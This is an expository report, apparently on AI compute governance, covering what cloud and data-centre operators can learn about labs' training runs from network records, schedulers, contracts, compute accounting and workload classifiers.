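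*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which each network card connects to four or eight parallel networks, called planes. When a connection starts, the card picks a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, divided equally among the planes. It writes the full path into each packet's address. If a packet goes missing, the card stops using that packet's path and tests it in the background until it works again.

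The switches only have to follow the addresses. OpenAI and Microsoft have turned off the software that lets switches calculate new routes, so the switches use fixed tables that administrators load at installation and almost never change. With MRC, training jobs can survive failures that used to stop them. During a run on 75,000 GPUs, administrators had to restart four switches in the upper tier of the network. Araujo and colleagues plot one case, in which the job slowed briefly when the switch failed and was unaffected when it restarted.

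MRC also changes who has the best information about the fabric. An agent on every server sends test packets through the network, and together the agents check every link once a millisecond. Araujo and colleagues consider this more reliable than the switches' own reports, because a faulty switch can appear healthy even when it has stopped forwarding data. Whoever administers the servers controls the agents, so on a lab-managed cluster the lab would have their link-by-link results and the operator would have only the switches' reports.

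Those records would still be useful because all of a card's traffic has to pass through the switches it connects to, so the switches' byte counts would show when a training step ends. MRC also keeps the planes equally loaded, so an operator could count the bytes on one plane and multiply by the number of planes. Flow records would be harder to use. Monitoring tools often recognize a flow by its addresses and port numbers, but MRC changes some of these from packet to packet, so one transfer could look like hundreds. A tool could recombine them by reading the final destination from a second address inside each packet. A system like LLMPrism would need this change before it could work on OpenAI's clusters, and nobody appears to have published a test.

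According to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026), MRC runs on all the company's largest GB200 clusters, including Abilene and Microsoft's Fairwater sites. OpenAI writes that when switches were restarted, "we didn't even need to coordinate" with the training teams, which suggests that its own staff administer the switches in at least one cluster. But OpenAI thanks Oracle and Microsoft for helping to deploy MRC and doesn't describe how the companies divide the work. If OpenAI runs the switches at Abilene, Oracle may own the servers there but have no flow records to report.

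Routing in the network card doesn't always give the lab control over the paths its data takes. Under NVIDIA's Astra design, the operator controls the cards' settings, and the operator's software would choose those paths.

### Optical switches in TPU clusters

Google connects parts of its TPU clusters with optical switches. SemiAnalysis explains that these switches use mirrors to send light from one fiber to another without converting it to an electrical signal. Because the switches don't decode the signal, they can't count bytes or record addresses. Their settings do show which groups of chips are connected, and the network equipment at each end can still measure traffic.

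Google's staff can look up those settings for Google's own data centers, but it's less clear who has them elsewhere. Google now sells TPUs to outside customers, beginning with Anthropic, and The Information reports that Google arranged for Fluidstack to help deliver them. Fluidstack appears to run the chips and networks at Anthropic's dedicated sites, but Google designed the optical switches and may have kept control of the software that sets them. Anthropic's software also needs information about how the chips are connected. The companies have not explained publicly who configures the switches, so a government would need to ask all three.

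### Metering outside traffic

Operators can also measure the traffic entering and leaving a cluster. CoreWeave, for example, offers a dashboard that shows traffic between each server and outside internet addresses, and says customers see the same measurements as its own staff. Encryption hides the content of this traffic but not its volume, timing or immediate destination.

This could help reveal a training run spread over several sites. Suppose two sites each train a copy of the 70-billion-parameter model and combine their results after every step. At two bytes per parameter, each site would have to send the other about 140 GB per step. If a step took 20 seconds, as in Meta's work on clusters of about 100,000 GPUs, the link would carry an average of 56 gigabits a second in each direction. The traffic would follow a pattern that repeated with each training step, and would go mainly to one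 destination.

Volume alone would not identify such a run, because a large serving cluster can send even more. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that chatbot services add about 200 bytes of formatting to every token, or word fragment, they send. The paper also considers a cluster of 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. At full capacity, that cluster would send 640 gigabits a second in formatting alone. Unlike the run's traffic, this traffic would go to many users and rise and fall with demand.

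A lab can also reduce the traffic between sites by combining their results less often. If two sites exchanged data every 100 steps instead of every step, the average traffic would fall from 56 gigabits a second to about half a gigabit, which would be easy to miss among ordinary file transfers. This matters if a lab splits a run to keep each site below a reporting threshold.

An internet meter might miss the relevant traffic entirely, because large companies often connect their data centers with private fiber. Araujo and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Microsoft have extended MRC's routing to carry traffic between clusters. For a complete figure, a government would need readings from every link that leaves the building, including those the lab leases directly from a carrier.

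### Proposals to tap network links

Counters and flow records describe traffic but don't include its content. Some researchers propose network taps, which copy the data on a link so that an inspector can check what the chips are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses taps as a way for rival states to verify that each is following agreed rules.

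Taps on individual chips would capture the most data, including tensor-parallel traffic and transfers to and from memory. But they would be very hard to build, because chipmakers package the memory with the chip and NVLink is proprietary. Taps between servers are more practical, since the links are slower and the equipment is easier to replace, but in the Llama example they would miss about 98% of the traffic between GPUs.

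Baker and colleagues propose using taps to record random samples of the data entering and leaving the chips, including the small programs that the chips run. The inspector would rerun some of these programs on secure hardware and compare the results. The inspector would then have to verify that the samples came from the declared training code and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call "an unsolved problem". They suggest either predicting what the declared code should send and looking for differences, or reconstructing the code from the samples.

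The amount of data is a serious obstacle. A single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so the system would have to sample heavily or analyze the data immediately. Encryption is another obstacle, because the tap records unreadable data if the chips encrypt what they send. The lab could release its keys to secure hardware for the inspection, if the chips allow that, or run without confidential computing most of the time, which could expose its work to the operator.

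Cankaya and colleagues propose a more limited system that taps only the connection to the outside world. They would place a gateway where the cluster decrypts incoming traffic, before the data reaches the servers. The gateway would hash the data passing in each direction. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't reveal the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and the company running the cluster would keep the original data.

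The inspector could later select some hashes and require the company to submit the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the declared work and check that it produced the same output. If the company had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record.

This design deals with the secrecy problem better than taps inside the cluster do. The gateway doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, because a passive splitter in the fiber lets the company confirm that only hashes reach the inspector. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and they expect the parts to be relatively cheap. But the company would have to store the data for as long as the agreement required. For a chatbot service, the data would include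 users' conversations, and storing them creates a privacy risk even if the inspector never reads them.

The gateway also can't detect undeclared training as it happens, because most of that traffic stays inside the cluster. It is meant to make the results of that training hard to take out. If the company served a secretly trained model from the same cluster, its answers should not match those the facility gets by rerunning the declared model. The system works only if data has no other way out of the building, so someone would have to inspect the site for hidden connections. Nobody has built the gateway yet, and Cankaya and colleagues leave taps on the internal fabric to later work.

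*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that countries could jointly monitor traffic in and out of data centers for the narrower purpose of reducing the risk that someone steals or otherwise improperly moves model weights. An operator could use its existing meters to watch for large, unexpected transfers, but it would still need the lab to explain what was in them, because a copy of a model's weights and an encrypted backup of the same size look alike from outside.

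## Job schedulers, monitoring software and training code

The scheduler is the first layer above the power supply that keeps a list of jobs. An operator that runs the scheduler can tell a government who started each job, on which servers and for how long. Other operators have to infer the jobs from power use, network traffic and repairs.

Labs mostly schedule jobs with Slurm, Kubernetes or both. Slurm comes from scientific supercomputing. Users submit jobs to a queue, and Slurm assigns each job a set of servers until it finishes. Kubernetes was developed to run websites and other services that should never stop. Users describe what should be running, and Kubernetes starts it in containers and replaces any that fail. It groups the containers into pods, each of which runs on a single server.

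### One training job, from submission to restart

To train a model on 1,000 servers under Slurm, an engineer writes a short script that names the job, requests the servers and contains the command that starts the training code. Slurm adds the job to its queue and ranks it by priority.

At large labs, the main training run has top priority, and spare servers stand by in case it loses one, according to Nanos and colleagues. Researchers mark smaller experiments as preemptible, so Slurm can stop them when a more important job needs the servers. Labs have a huge backlog of these experiments, such as comparisons of learning rates or training data mixtures, so they can always fill the spare servers. A complete list of jobs might therefore contain one very large job and thousands of small ones.

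Slurm chooses which servers run a job. On NVIDIA's rack-scale machines, a plug-in identifies the servers that share the fast links within a rack, so that Slurm can keep a job inside one such group if it fits. For this, Slurm needs the number and position of the GPUs but no information about the model. Kubernetes needs no information about the model either. In an example from NVIDIA, the request consists of a container image, a command called "test-workload" and four GPUs on each of 18 servers.

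Once the training code is running on every server, Slurm does little until the job ends. The training code connects the GPUs, reads the data and periodically saves a checkpoint. Slurm can record how many bytes a job writes to disk, but it has no field for whether those bytes were a checkpoint.

If a server fails, Slurm normally ends the whole job, records which server failed and puts the job back in the queue. The job then restarts with a spare server, and the training code continues from the latest checkpoint.

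Restarts can make job records misleading. SchedMD, the company that develops Slurm, explains why in *sacct*, its manual for the command that displays those records. By default, the command shows only the latest attempt at a restarted job, and Slurm resets the submission time when it requeues a job. A government that received the default list could mistake a three-month training run for a job that began last night. A separate field that counts restarts would reveal the mistake. But if the lab submits a new job after each failure, the count stays at zero, and only similar names, folders and sizes connect the attempts.

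### What Slurm records and leaves out

Slurm offers more than 100 fields for each job. The most useful to a government are probably the user, the job name, the list of servers, the start and end times, and the exit code, a number that shows whether the program ended normally. Slurm also stores the full command that submitted the job and the folder it ran in. It can report the energy a job used, although SchedMD warns that this figure is accurate only if the job had its servers to itself, as large training jobs usually do.

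No field in a Slurm job record identifies the model, the training data or the purpose of the work. The job name and folder may contain clues, and the command may point to a file of training settings. But the lab chooses all of these, and Slurm doesn't check that they're accurate, so a lab could call its largest training run "test7". An exit code of zero means that the program ended without reporting an error, which doesn't show whether the model turned out well.

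Slurm can store two much more informative items, the job's script and its environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts), but only if an administrator has turned this on. Labs have a good reason to leave it off, since environment variables often contain passwords. Administrators can also edit some fields after a job has finished, including its comments and one of its exit codes.

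### Who holds the job records

The table shows which records the operator would hold in three arrangements. In the middle one, the operator runs Kubernetes and the lab runs its own scheduler inside it.

| Information | Managed Slurm | Managed Kubernetes with the lab's scheduler | Bare metal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submitted the job | User name | Perhaps only the team | None |
| Job name and command | Each job's | Each pod's | None |
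| Servers used | Each job's | Each pod's | All servers supplied to the lab |
| Start and end | Each job's | Each pod's | Dates when servers entered and left service |
| Exit status | Each job's | Each pod's | None |
| Model, data and purpose | Clues in names | Clues in names | None |

CoreWeave's managed Slurm runs on top of its managed Kubernetes, so there are two sets of records. Slurm passes some details of each job to Kubernetes, which labels its own version of the job with the matching priority group. CoreWeave runs both programs and can compare their records.

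The middle column depends on how the lab's scheduler works. Some schedulers create new pods for every job, so the operator's Kubernetes holds nearly as much information as managed Slurm would. Others keep one pod running on each server and send jobs into it, so the operator would have a record of the pods but not of the jobs inside them.

Kubernetes records on Amazon's HyperPod, a service for running large training clusters, can show how much computing each team and task used. AWS's *Usage reporting for cost attribution in SageMaker HyperPod* describes a summary report of each team's computing hours and a detailed report that breaks them down by task. In AWS's example, the administrator of a cluster shared by 20 teams finds that Team A used 200 GPU-hours, 170 from its own quota and 30 borrowed from the shared pool, and sends it an invoice. The reports cover every part of the cluster that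 Kubernetes manages, so they also count work that a team starts outside the quota system.

A government might want reports very similar to these, but the customer's administrator sets up the software and produces them. Amazon doesn't need them to charge for the cluster. AWS's *GPU Cost Allocation from CUR* explains how customers with Slurm clusters can divide the bill themselves. The bill lists the type of server and its cost. The customer works out the hourly price of one GPU and multiplies it by the GPU-hours in its own Slurm records. If a server with eight GPUs cost $40 an hour, a team that used 200 GPU-hours would owe $1,000. The customer supplies the names of users, teams and projects.

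Amazon runs the central Kubernetes software in this service, so it could probably extract some of the same data if a law required it. Amazon would have to act reasonably quickly, because the usage reports go back only 180 days by default, although customers can extend this. A government might not ask about a model until well after its training ended.

A lab that rents bare-metal servers keeps all the job records. OpenAI has this arrangement with CoreWeave, at least under the contract they signed in May 2025. That contract, a *Master Services Agreement* subtitled "Bare Metal Environment", makes OpenAI solely responsible for the software environment it sets up on the servers. CoreWeave therefore holds hardware records for OpenAI but probably no list of its jobs. CoreWeave's contract with Meta covers a wider range of services and leaves the choice to separate order forms, so Meta could be using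 any of CoreWeave's products.

### One allocation that never ends

A lab can keep its individual jobs out of the operator's records, even when the operator runs the scheduler, by submitting a single job that requests every server and has no time limit. When that job starts, the lab runs its own program on each server to divide the work. If the scheduler is Slurm, the operator would see one user, one job name, every server, a start date, a time limit of "UNLIMITED" and an end time of "Unknown".

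To use a permanent job this way, the lab would have to start its programs without Slurm's own tools. Slurm keeps a separate entry, with times and an exit code, for each step launched with those tools, and these entries would give the operator back much of the list. The lab would also have to change Slurm's normal response to a failed server, or the permanent job would end several times a day on a large cluster.

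On Kubernetes, the lab could get the same result with one long-lived pod per server. If the lab used 10,000 servers with eight GPUs each, a usage report for a 30-day month would show 57.6 million GPU-hours. That figure would be correct, but it could cover one training run, 5,000 experiments or a month of answering users' questions.

There doesn't appear to be a public example of a lab holding a permanent allocation on an operator's scheduler. A lab would have ordinary reasons to do so, because it could start new experiments without waiting in the operator's queue and use the same tools and recovery methods on every provider's machines. So an operator that noticed a permanent allocation could not treat it as a sign of concealment.

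A bare-metal contract has much the same effect. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave lets it order "Reserved Instances", which give it exclusive use of a fixed amount of computing power. CoreWeave's equivalent of the job record is the order form, which shows one customer, a number of servers and a start date. To find the separate jobs, an operator would have to use data from lower layers, for example by reconstructing the jobs from network traffic, as Huawei's engineers did.

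### What stays with the lab

The information missing from the scheduler's record is mostly in the lab's training code and related files. The code defines the model's architecture and how it learns, while separate files contain the training data. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Checkpoints contain the model at various stages of training, and evaluations show what it can do. A government checking whether a training run had produced a dangerous ability would care most about the evaluations, which may run as a few small jobs that look unimportant in the scheduler's list.

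The data and checkpoints may be on the operator's disks, and the code is in its servers' memory while the job runs. Encryption, access controls or the operator's contract usually prevent it from reading them.

The lab's plan for combining jobs may not be on any one operator's equipment. Forlini reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company's orchestration layer, which assigns work across chip types and clouds, is meant to lower costs and reduce dependence on any one supplier. Anthropic is still adding suppliers. In April 2026, it agreed to rent several kinds of NVIDIA chips from CoreWeave under a multiyear deal, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) values in the billions of dollars.

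Anthropic can move work between providers, so an operator whose cluster goes idle can't tell whether a training run finished, failed or moved to a cheaper provider.

The quoted parts of the prospectus describe choosing where each workload runs, but don't mention Anthropic splitting one training run between providers. Splitting the main phase of training would be difficult because the chips have to exchange results at every step, so one operator may host all of it. That phase has traditionally used the most computing power, so an operator hosting all of it would have far more to report than the others.

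Later phases are easier to spread across clusters. In reinforcement learning, one group of chips can generate answers while another updates the model, and the two groups exchange much less data than chips that train together. Labs can also run evaluations and produce artificial training data almost anywhere. Suppose three operators each reported that a lab had kept 40,000 chips busy for two months. From these reports, a government couldn't tell whether the lab had developed one model on all three clusters or a different model on each. It also couldn't add up the three figures without adjusting for the speed of each type of chip. To connect the work to a particular model, it would need records from the lab's orchestration software, which no operator has.

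### How operators learn more than their records show

Operators sometimes learn about a lab's work because the lab needs their help. An engineer who reports a slow job may have to describe it, and error logs can contain program names and file paths. At the South Korean cluster with the slow startup, for example, the companies had to combine their records. Staff who work on such a problem may learn a good deal about the training run, but what they learn remains in support tickets and their memories rather than in a database of jobs.

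Some operators build this kind of help into their monitoring software. CoreWeave (2025) announced that its tool for finding slow GPUs can distinguish the individual processes within a training job. The tool relies on signals from NCCL, the communication library that the job uses. CoreWeave's software also sends some incidents directly to its operations staff. Customers can receive a continuous copy of CoreWeave's access logs to check who has looked at their systems. These features are part of CoreWeave's managed platform, and a lab running its own software on bare metal would not have to use them.

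Work on chip software probably reveals more. Code written for NVIDIA's GPUs needs changes before it runs well on another company's chips, and that company's engineers are often the best people to help. Amazon designs Trainium chips and Google designs TPUs, and both companies operate many of the clusters that use them. When their engineers help a lab, they may learn which calculations dominate its training and how it divides its models among chips. CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI also allows for joint work. It forbids CoreWeave from working out the source code or algorithms in OpenAI's environment, but makes an exception for development activities that both companies agree on. CoreWeave has redacted part of this clause, so the public version doesn't show which activities the companies meant.

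The operators with the best information may be those that sell training tools. In May 2025, CoreWeave bought Weights & Biases, whose software researchers use to record the settings of each training run and track how the model's errors fall. Schedulers lack this information. Nanos and colleagues report that some customers have built enormous logging systems around the software. CoreWeave has since added hardware errors to the same dashboards, so researchers can see when a fault affected their run. In September 2025, CoreWeave also bought OpenPipe, which makes tools for training AI agents.

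Weights & Biases, a CoreWeave subsidiary, could hold detailed records of a lab's training runs, including runs on other companies' clusters, if the lab lets it store them. The lab can avoid this by hosting the Weights & Biases software itself. If it doesn't, the software contract may still bar the subsidiary from sharing the records with the people who run CoreWeave's clusters.

Canini and colleagues note that fully managed training platforms, such as Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's SageMaker, can automate some choices about a model's architecture and hyperparameters, which limits the customer's control. When the platform makes those choices, the operator's software must have the details. Leading labs are unlikely to train their main models this way, because those choices are a large part of what they compete on.

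### What contracts let operators read and keep

Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave may not access, use or disclose anything that OpenAI stores or creates on the servers, unless a law or a binding demand from the authorities requires it. Even then, CoreWeave must notify OpenAI first and help it seek a court order to keep the information confidential. CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to examine the data for legal problems, and must follow a policy of retaining none of it.

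The contract also limits the statistics CoreWeave may compile about its own performance. These can include uptime, error rates and capacity utilization, but must not be detailed enough to reveal OpenAI's data or confidential information. CoreWeave can therefore record how heavily OpenAI uses the cluster, but it would probably break the contract if it reconstructed OpenAI's training jobs from network traffic.

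CoreWeave also has little commercial reason to look for misuse. If OpenAI used the servers illegally, CoreWeave couldn't end the contract for that reason. Its only remedy would be to require OpenAI to cover the cost of resulting claims from third parties.

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta gives CoreWeave more freedom than OpenAI's contract does. CoreWeave can access information to answer support requests, deal with technical problems and investigate security risks, and it can use Meta's data as far as necessary to provide the service. It doesn't have to examine the data for legal problems, but unlike OpenAI's contract, the agreement doesn't deny it the right to do so. When the agreement ends, CoreWeave deletes the data at Meta's request, after a recovery period. The contracts may differ because they cover different products, since an operator can't support a managed scheduler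 without seeing some of the customer's jobs.

Customers who accept an operator's standard terms may get less protection than those who negotiate their own. Under the terms for ARENA, a service that customers may not use for production work, CoreWeave can use customer data in any way "necessary or useful" for providing the service. An operator's largest customers negotiate their terms, so a government that studied only the standard ones could overestimate what the operator may learn about those customers.

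Both large contracts let CoreWeave comply with the law. If it volunteered a report on OpenAI's work, it would risk breaching its duty of confidentiality, which covers what it observes as well as what OpenAI tells it. A legally required report would avoid this risk, although CoreWeave could disclose only the part that its lawyers considered compulsory. A court order that arrived after a training run could obtain only the records that CoreWeave had kept, which would be few under OpenAI's contract. A government that wanted more detailed records would have to require CoreWeave to start keeping them before the run began.

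## What an operator's records can show about a workload

An operator can learn more by combining power readings, network counters, repair logs and a job list, if it has one, than from any one of them alone. Heim and colleagues sorted the data that cloud providers hold into five categories and considered how a customer might distort each one. They relied partly on the privacy policies of six providers, including CoreWeave and Fluidstack, and on six interviews with providers, completed in February 2024. In the table, a node is a single server.

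| Category | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | How a customer could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, internet addresses, login times | Yes | Give false details |
| Billing | Number and type of servers, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster-level | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service healthy | Change how the work runs, probably slowing it down |
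| Node-level | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers did | Change how the work runs, probably slowing it down |
| Workload-level | Code, data, training settings | No | Does not arise, because providers don't inspect it |

Some of these entries change when one lab rents a whole cluster for years. A small customer who pays by card could realistically give false details, but a lab that has signed a contract worth billions of dollars is much less likely to. The records are more likely to be incomplete because the cluster is rented through a chain of contracts and the landlord knows only its own tenant.

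Billing records are the hardest to falsify, but they show less about a dedicated cluster than about an ordinary cloud account. If a cloud customer rents 1,000 servers for six weeks, the bill shows roughly how large the job was and how long it took. A lab with a five-year reservation pays the same whether its chips are training, serving users or idle. Cluster-level data are more useful on a dedicated cluster, because all the power and traffic belong to one customer. What the operator can collect from individual nodes depends on who runs the operating system.

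In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that estimating a customer's total computing was feasible and that recognizing large-scale training and inference was "likely feasible". They considered it impossible to verify a lab's code or data without looking at them, unless confidential computing matured. Since then, clusters have grown much larger, and researchers have tested the recognition methods on deliberately disguised training.

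### Compute accounting

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer or a workload has used. The basic formula is

C = n × p × u × t

where C is the number of operations, n is the number of chips, p is the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, u is utilization (the share of that peak the chips actually achieve) and t is the time in seconds. An operator that owns the chips knows n and t from its inventory and bills, and can look up p in the vendor's specifications. It has to measure or assume u.

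Heim and colleagues give an example based on a US executive order that, until its repeal in January 2025, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. They say that a customer would need about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilization, to reach that number. An H100 can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the formula gives

60,000 × 989 trillion × 0.34 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶

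This is more than 1.5 times the threshold. About 38,000 chips would be enough to reach it, and 60,000 would be the right number only if utilization were about 22%. A government that used the 60,000 figure to decide which clusters to ask about would overlook any cluster with between 38,000 and 60,000 chips.

Both numbers are small by the standards of late 2026. Epoch AI puts the Abilene site at about 1.02 million H100 equivalents, measured in 8-bit operations. NVIDIA's recent chips do 16-bit work at about half that speed. At 34% utilization, the whole site would do about 3.4 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations a second and would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 3.4 days. The six buildings that Oracle has confirmed as delivered would take about 4.5 days. If OpenAI trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilization, both times would be halved.

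Operators' inventories could greatly improve outsiders' estimates of a company's computing capacity. Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025 in two ways. The estimate based on the electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed was 1.74 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. The estimate based on reported spending on cloud services was 1.64 million, with an even wider range. If every operator reported how many chips of each type it had assigned to OpenAI, and for which dates, most of that uncertainty would disappear.

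The total doesn't show how OpenAI divided the capacity between jobs. In 30 days, Abilene could carry out about 8.9 × 10²⁶ operations. That could be one training run, eight runs that each passed 10²⁶, thousands of small experiments, or no training at all. Capacity limits the size of any single run, and the formula is most useful when that limit is low. A customer with 5,000 H100s for 90 days could do only about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at the same utilization, so an operator could say with some confidence that the customer hadn't completed a 10²⁶ run on those machines alone. For a large dedicated cluster, the limit is nearly always above the threshold, so the calculation rules out very little.

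Measuring utilization would give a better estimate than assuming 34%, but the operator has to choose the right measurement. The utilization reading that GPUs commonly report is the share of time the chip was doing something. A GPU can show as 100% busy while running at a third of its peak speed, and in that case an operator who put the reading into the formula would overestimate the total about threefold. Tensor-core activity is a better measure. Heim and colleagues also suggest using the chips' instruction counters, the data flowing to and from their memory, traffic between servers, and power, though they caution that power doesn't rise in proportion to performance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes getting a dependable count from meters built into the chip, which would track clock cycles or a similar measure of activity.

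Even a perfect count would include work that contributed nothing to the finished model, such as steps the lab repeated after a failure or filler calculations that smoothed the power supply. So a measured total is also an upper limit, although a much tighter one.

### Classifying work from several kinds of record

Workload classification means inferring the type of work from outside measurements. The crudest method is to look at what the customer ordered. In 2024, Heim and colleagues could reasonably say that a customer who wanted tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. Such an order is now a poor guide, because labs rent clusters of that size to answer users' questions, as Anthropic planned to do at Colossus 1.

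A better method combines several signs. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, to send data between servers in the patterns that parallel training produces, and to exchange little data with the internet. If a lab managed the cluster but the operator still ran the switches and the outside connection, the operator could get all of this from its own equipment except the chips' activity. It might get the chips' activity from the management processors.

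The early evidence came from the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains node-level measurements from over 3,000 workloads on AI chips. Classifiers trained on these data identified AI workloads from ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that the result would hold on a commercial cluster. Researchers had run most of the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds and sizes of hardware, and probably with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Nobody had tried to fool the classifiers. A government would also care about distinguishing training from inference, which is a different task from distinguishing architectures.

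Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, addressed several of these doubts. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The training runs included models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the other runs included chatbots, physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They collected nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. GPUs already provide these readings, which don't contain any of the workload's code or data.

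The classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other runs as training. It works partly because training includes a step that answering questions doesn't. To learn from an example, a model first processes it, then works backward to calculate how its parameters should change. The backward step takes about twice as many operations as the first.

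Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response, which produced 20 families of disguise. They tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Its accuracy averaged 92% but was below 90% on five families. It detected at least 99.6% of training that used several GPUs. Accuracy was lowest, at 43%, on a disguise that exploited weaknesses they had found by studying earlier classifiers. This disguise mixed other work with a light form of fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. Because the weakest result comes from small training jobs, it provides little evidence about whether a lab could hide a run on tens of thousands of chips.

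Gargiulo and Kulp got similar accuracy from the power draw of a single GPU, and Huawei's engineers used network records alone to list the training jobs on 2,880 GPUs. But Rahman and Tajdari used machines with no more than eight GPUs. No published test appears to combine billing, power, network and chip records from a cluster of tens of thousands of chips. Such a test would probably be easier in one respect, because a large run leaves the same traces on thousands of machines at once.

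Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only its own programs, while the cloud company controls the operating system that collects the readings. On a lab-managed bare-metal cluster, the lab also controls the operating system and could withhold or change the readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) addresses this problem by looking for signs of activity in how long calculations and memory accesses take, without relying on trusted firmware or the vendor's counters. The lab would presumably still have to allow these measurements on a running cluster. Readings from the management processors would be more practical, but it is not known whether the classifier would work as well with them alone.

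### How many false alarms are acceptable

With a 3% error rate, an operator that classified 10,000 GPUs separately while all of them were serving users could expect about 300 false alarms. A training run on the same GPUs would set off nearly all of them together for weeks, so the operator could ignore scattered alarms and look for large groups. This works only if the errors are scattered. If one piece of serving software happened to resemble training, every GPU running it would produce the same false alarm, and the operator would have convincing but false evidence of a training run.

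Researchers disagree about how much false alarms matter. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5% error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, prefer false alarms to missed training runs. They argue that so few companies can afford to train the largest models that a government could follow up every alarm. Rahman and Tajdari note that the same classifier can suit either preference because its user sets the confidence threshold for raising an alarm. They expect a regulator to set a lower threshold than a cloud company would.

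For dedicated clusters, Seferis and Fist have the stronger argument. The customers are a handful of labs that regulators already know, and most would readily agree that they train models. An alarm would be a reason to talk to the lab, but treating it as a finding that the lab had broken a rule would be a mistake.

### Reinforcement learning and clusters with mixed work

All these methods assume that training and inference are distinct activities, but reinforcement learning combines them. If one group of chips generates answers while another updates the model, an operator that classifies each server on its own would probably label the first group as inference and the second as training, and would miss that both belong to one run.

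Suppose a lab uses 100,000 H100s for 40 days of reinforcement learning, with 70% of them generating answers and 30% updating the model. At 34% utilization, the chips together carry out about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the old US threshold. The updating chips account for only about 3.5 × 10²⁵, well under it. Whether the lab has to report the run therefore depends on whether the law counts the operations used to generate answers, and an operator can't settle that by measuring more accurately.

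Combining switch records with records of internet traffic would help an operator recognize a reinforcement learning run. Chips that serve users send their answers out of the building, and their workload rises and falls with users' daily activity. Chips that generate answers for reinforcement learning mostly send them to other chips in the same cluster, and regularly receive an updated copy of the model. Nobody seems to have tested this method, and Rahman and Tajdari's list of training categories doesn't include reinforcement learning.

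The table shows how several kinds of work would probably look to an operator with good network and chip records. The last column is inferred from how each kind of work operates.

| Work | Purpose | What the operator would probably observe |
|---|---|---|
| Main phase of training | Research | Steady, synchronized computing with little outside traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | Research | Some chips training, others generating answers that stay in the cluster |
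| Evaluations and artificial training data | Research | Chips generating answers that mostly stay in the cluster |
| Answering users | Serving | Chips generating answers that leave the cluster |
| Fine-tuning a model for a customer | Serving | Small training jobs |

A lab can also switch a cluster from one purpose to another, for instance by giving researchers the chips that users don't need at night. If whole groups of servers switched for hours at a time, outside traffic would fall as fabric traffic rose, and the operator could record roughly when the switch happened. Switches are harder to record if the same chips do both kinds of work within seconds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they converge, and that the distinction may stop being a reliable basis for rules.

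### Could an operator have produced Anthropic's research figures?

Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. Most of it paid for research and development. Serving Claude's customers accounted for an estimated share of less than a third, or under about $3 billion. A government might want this split for every lab, preferably from a source independent of the lab.

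Outsiders can already use financial data, without records from any machine, to estimate roughly how an AI company's computing spending divides between research and inference. For 2025, Epoch AI took Anthropic's spending on research computing to be $4.1 billion, the amount The Information reported the company had spent on training. Epoch AI estimated the cost of inference from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%, which would leave 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of serving customers.

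An operator would start with different information and would have trouble reaching the same result. Even if it sorted every hour of chip time correctly into training and inference, it would understate research, because evaluations, synthetic data generation and much of reinforcement learning are research that looks like inference. Adding data on internet traffic would correct some of this error, and an operator that could tell which chips were answering outside users might get reasonably close for its own cluster.

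The operator couldn't calculate the company-wide figure from its own records. That would take every provider's chip-hours and prices, and only Anthropic has both.

Amazon and Google sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, so they know, without classifying any workloads, that this computing serves customers. Epoch AI estimates that such services, including Microsoft's, used about 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. For the rest, the providers would have to infer the purpose or ask Anthropic.

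### Checking a lab's declaration

Asking the customer may be the best approach, because checking a statement is easier than working out from nothing what a cluster is doing. Heim and colleagues propose that a provider verify the customer's identity, collect a declaration of what the customer intends to run, compare it with an automatic classification of the workload, and follow up when the two disagree or the classification is uncertain. They suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

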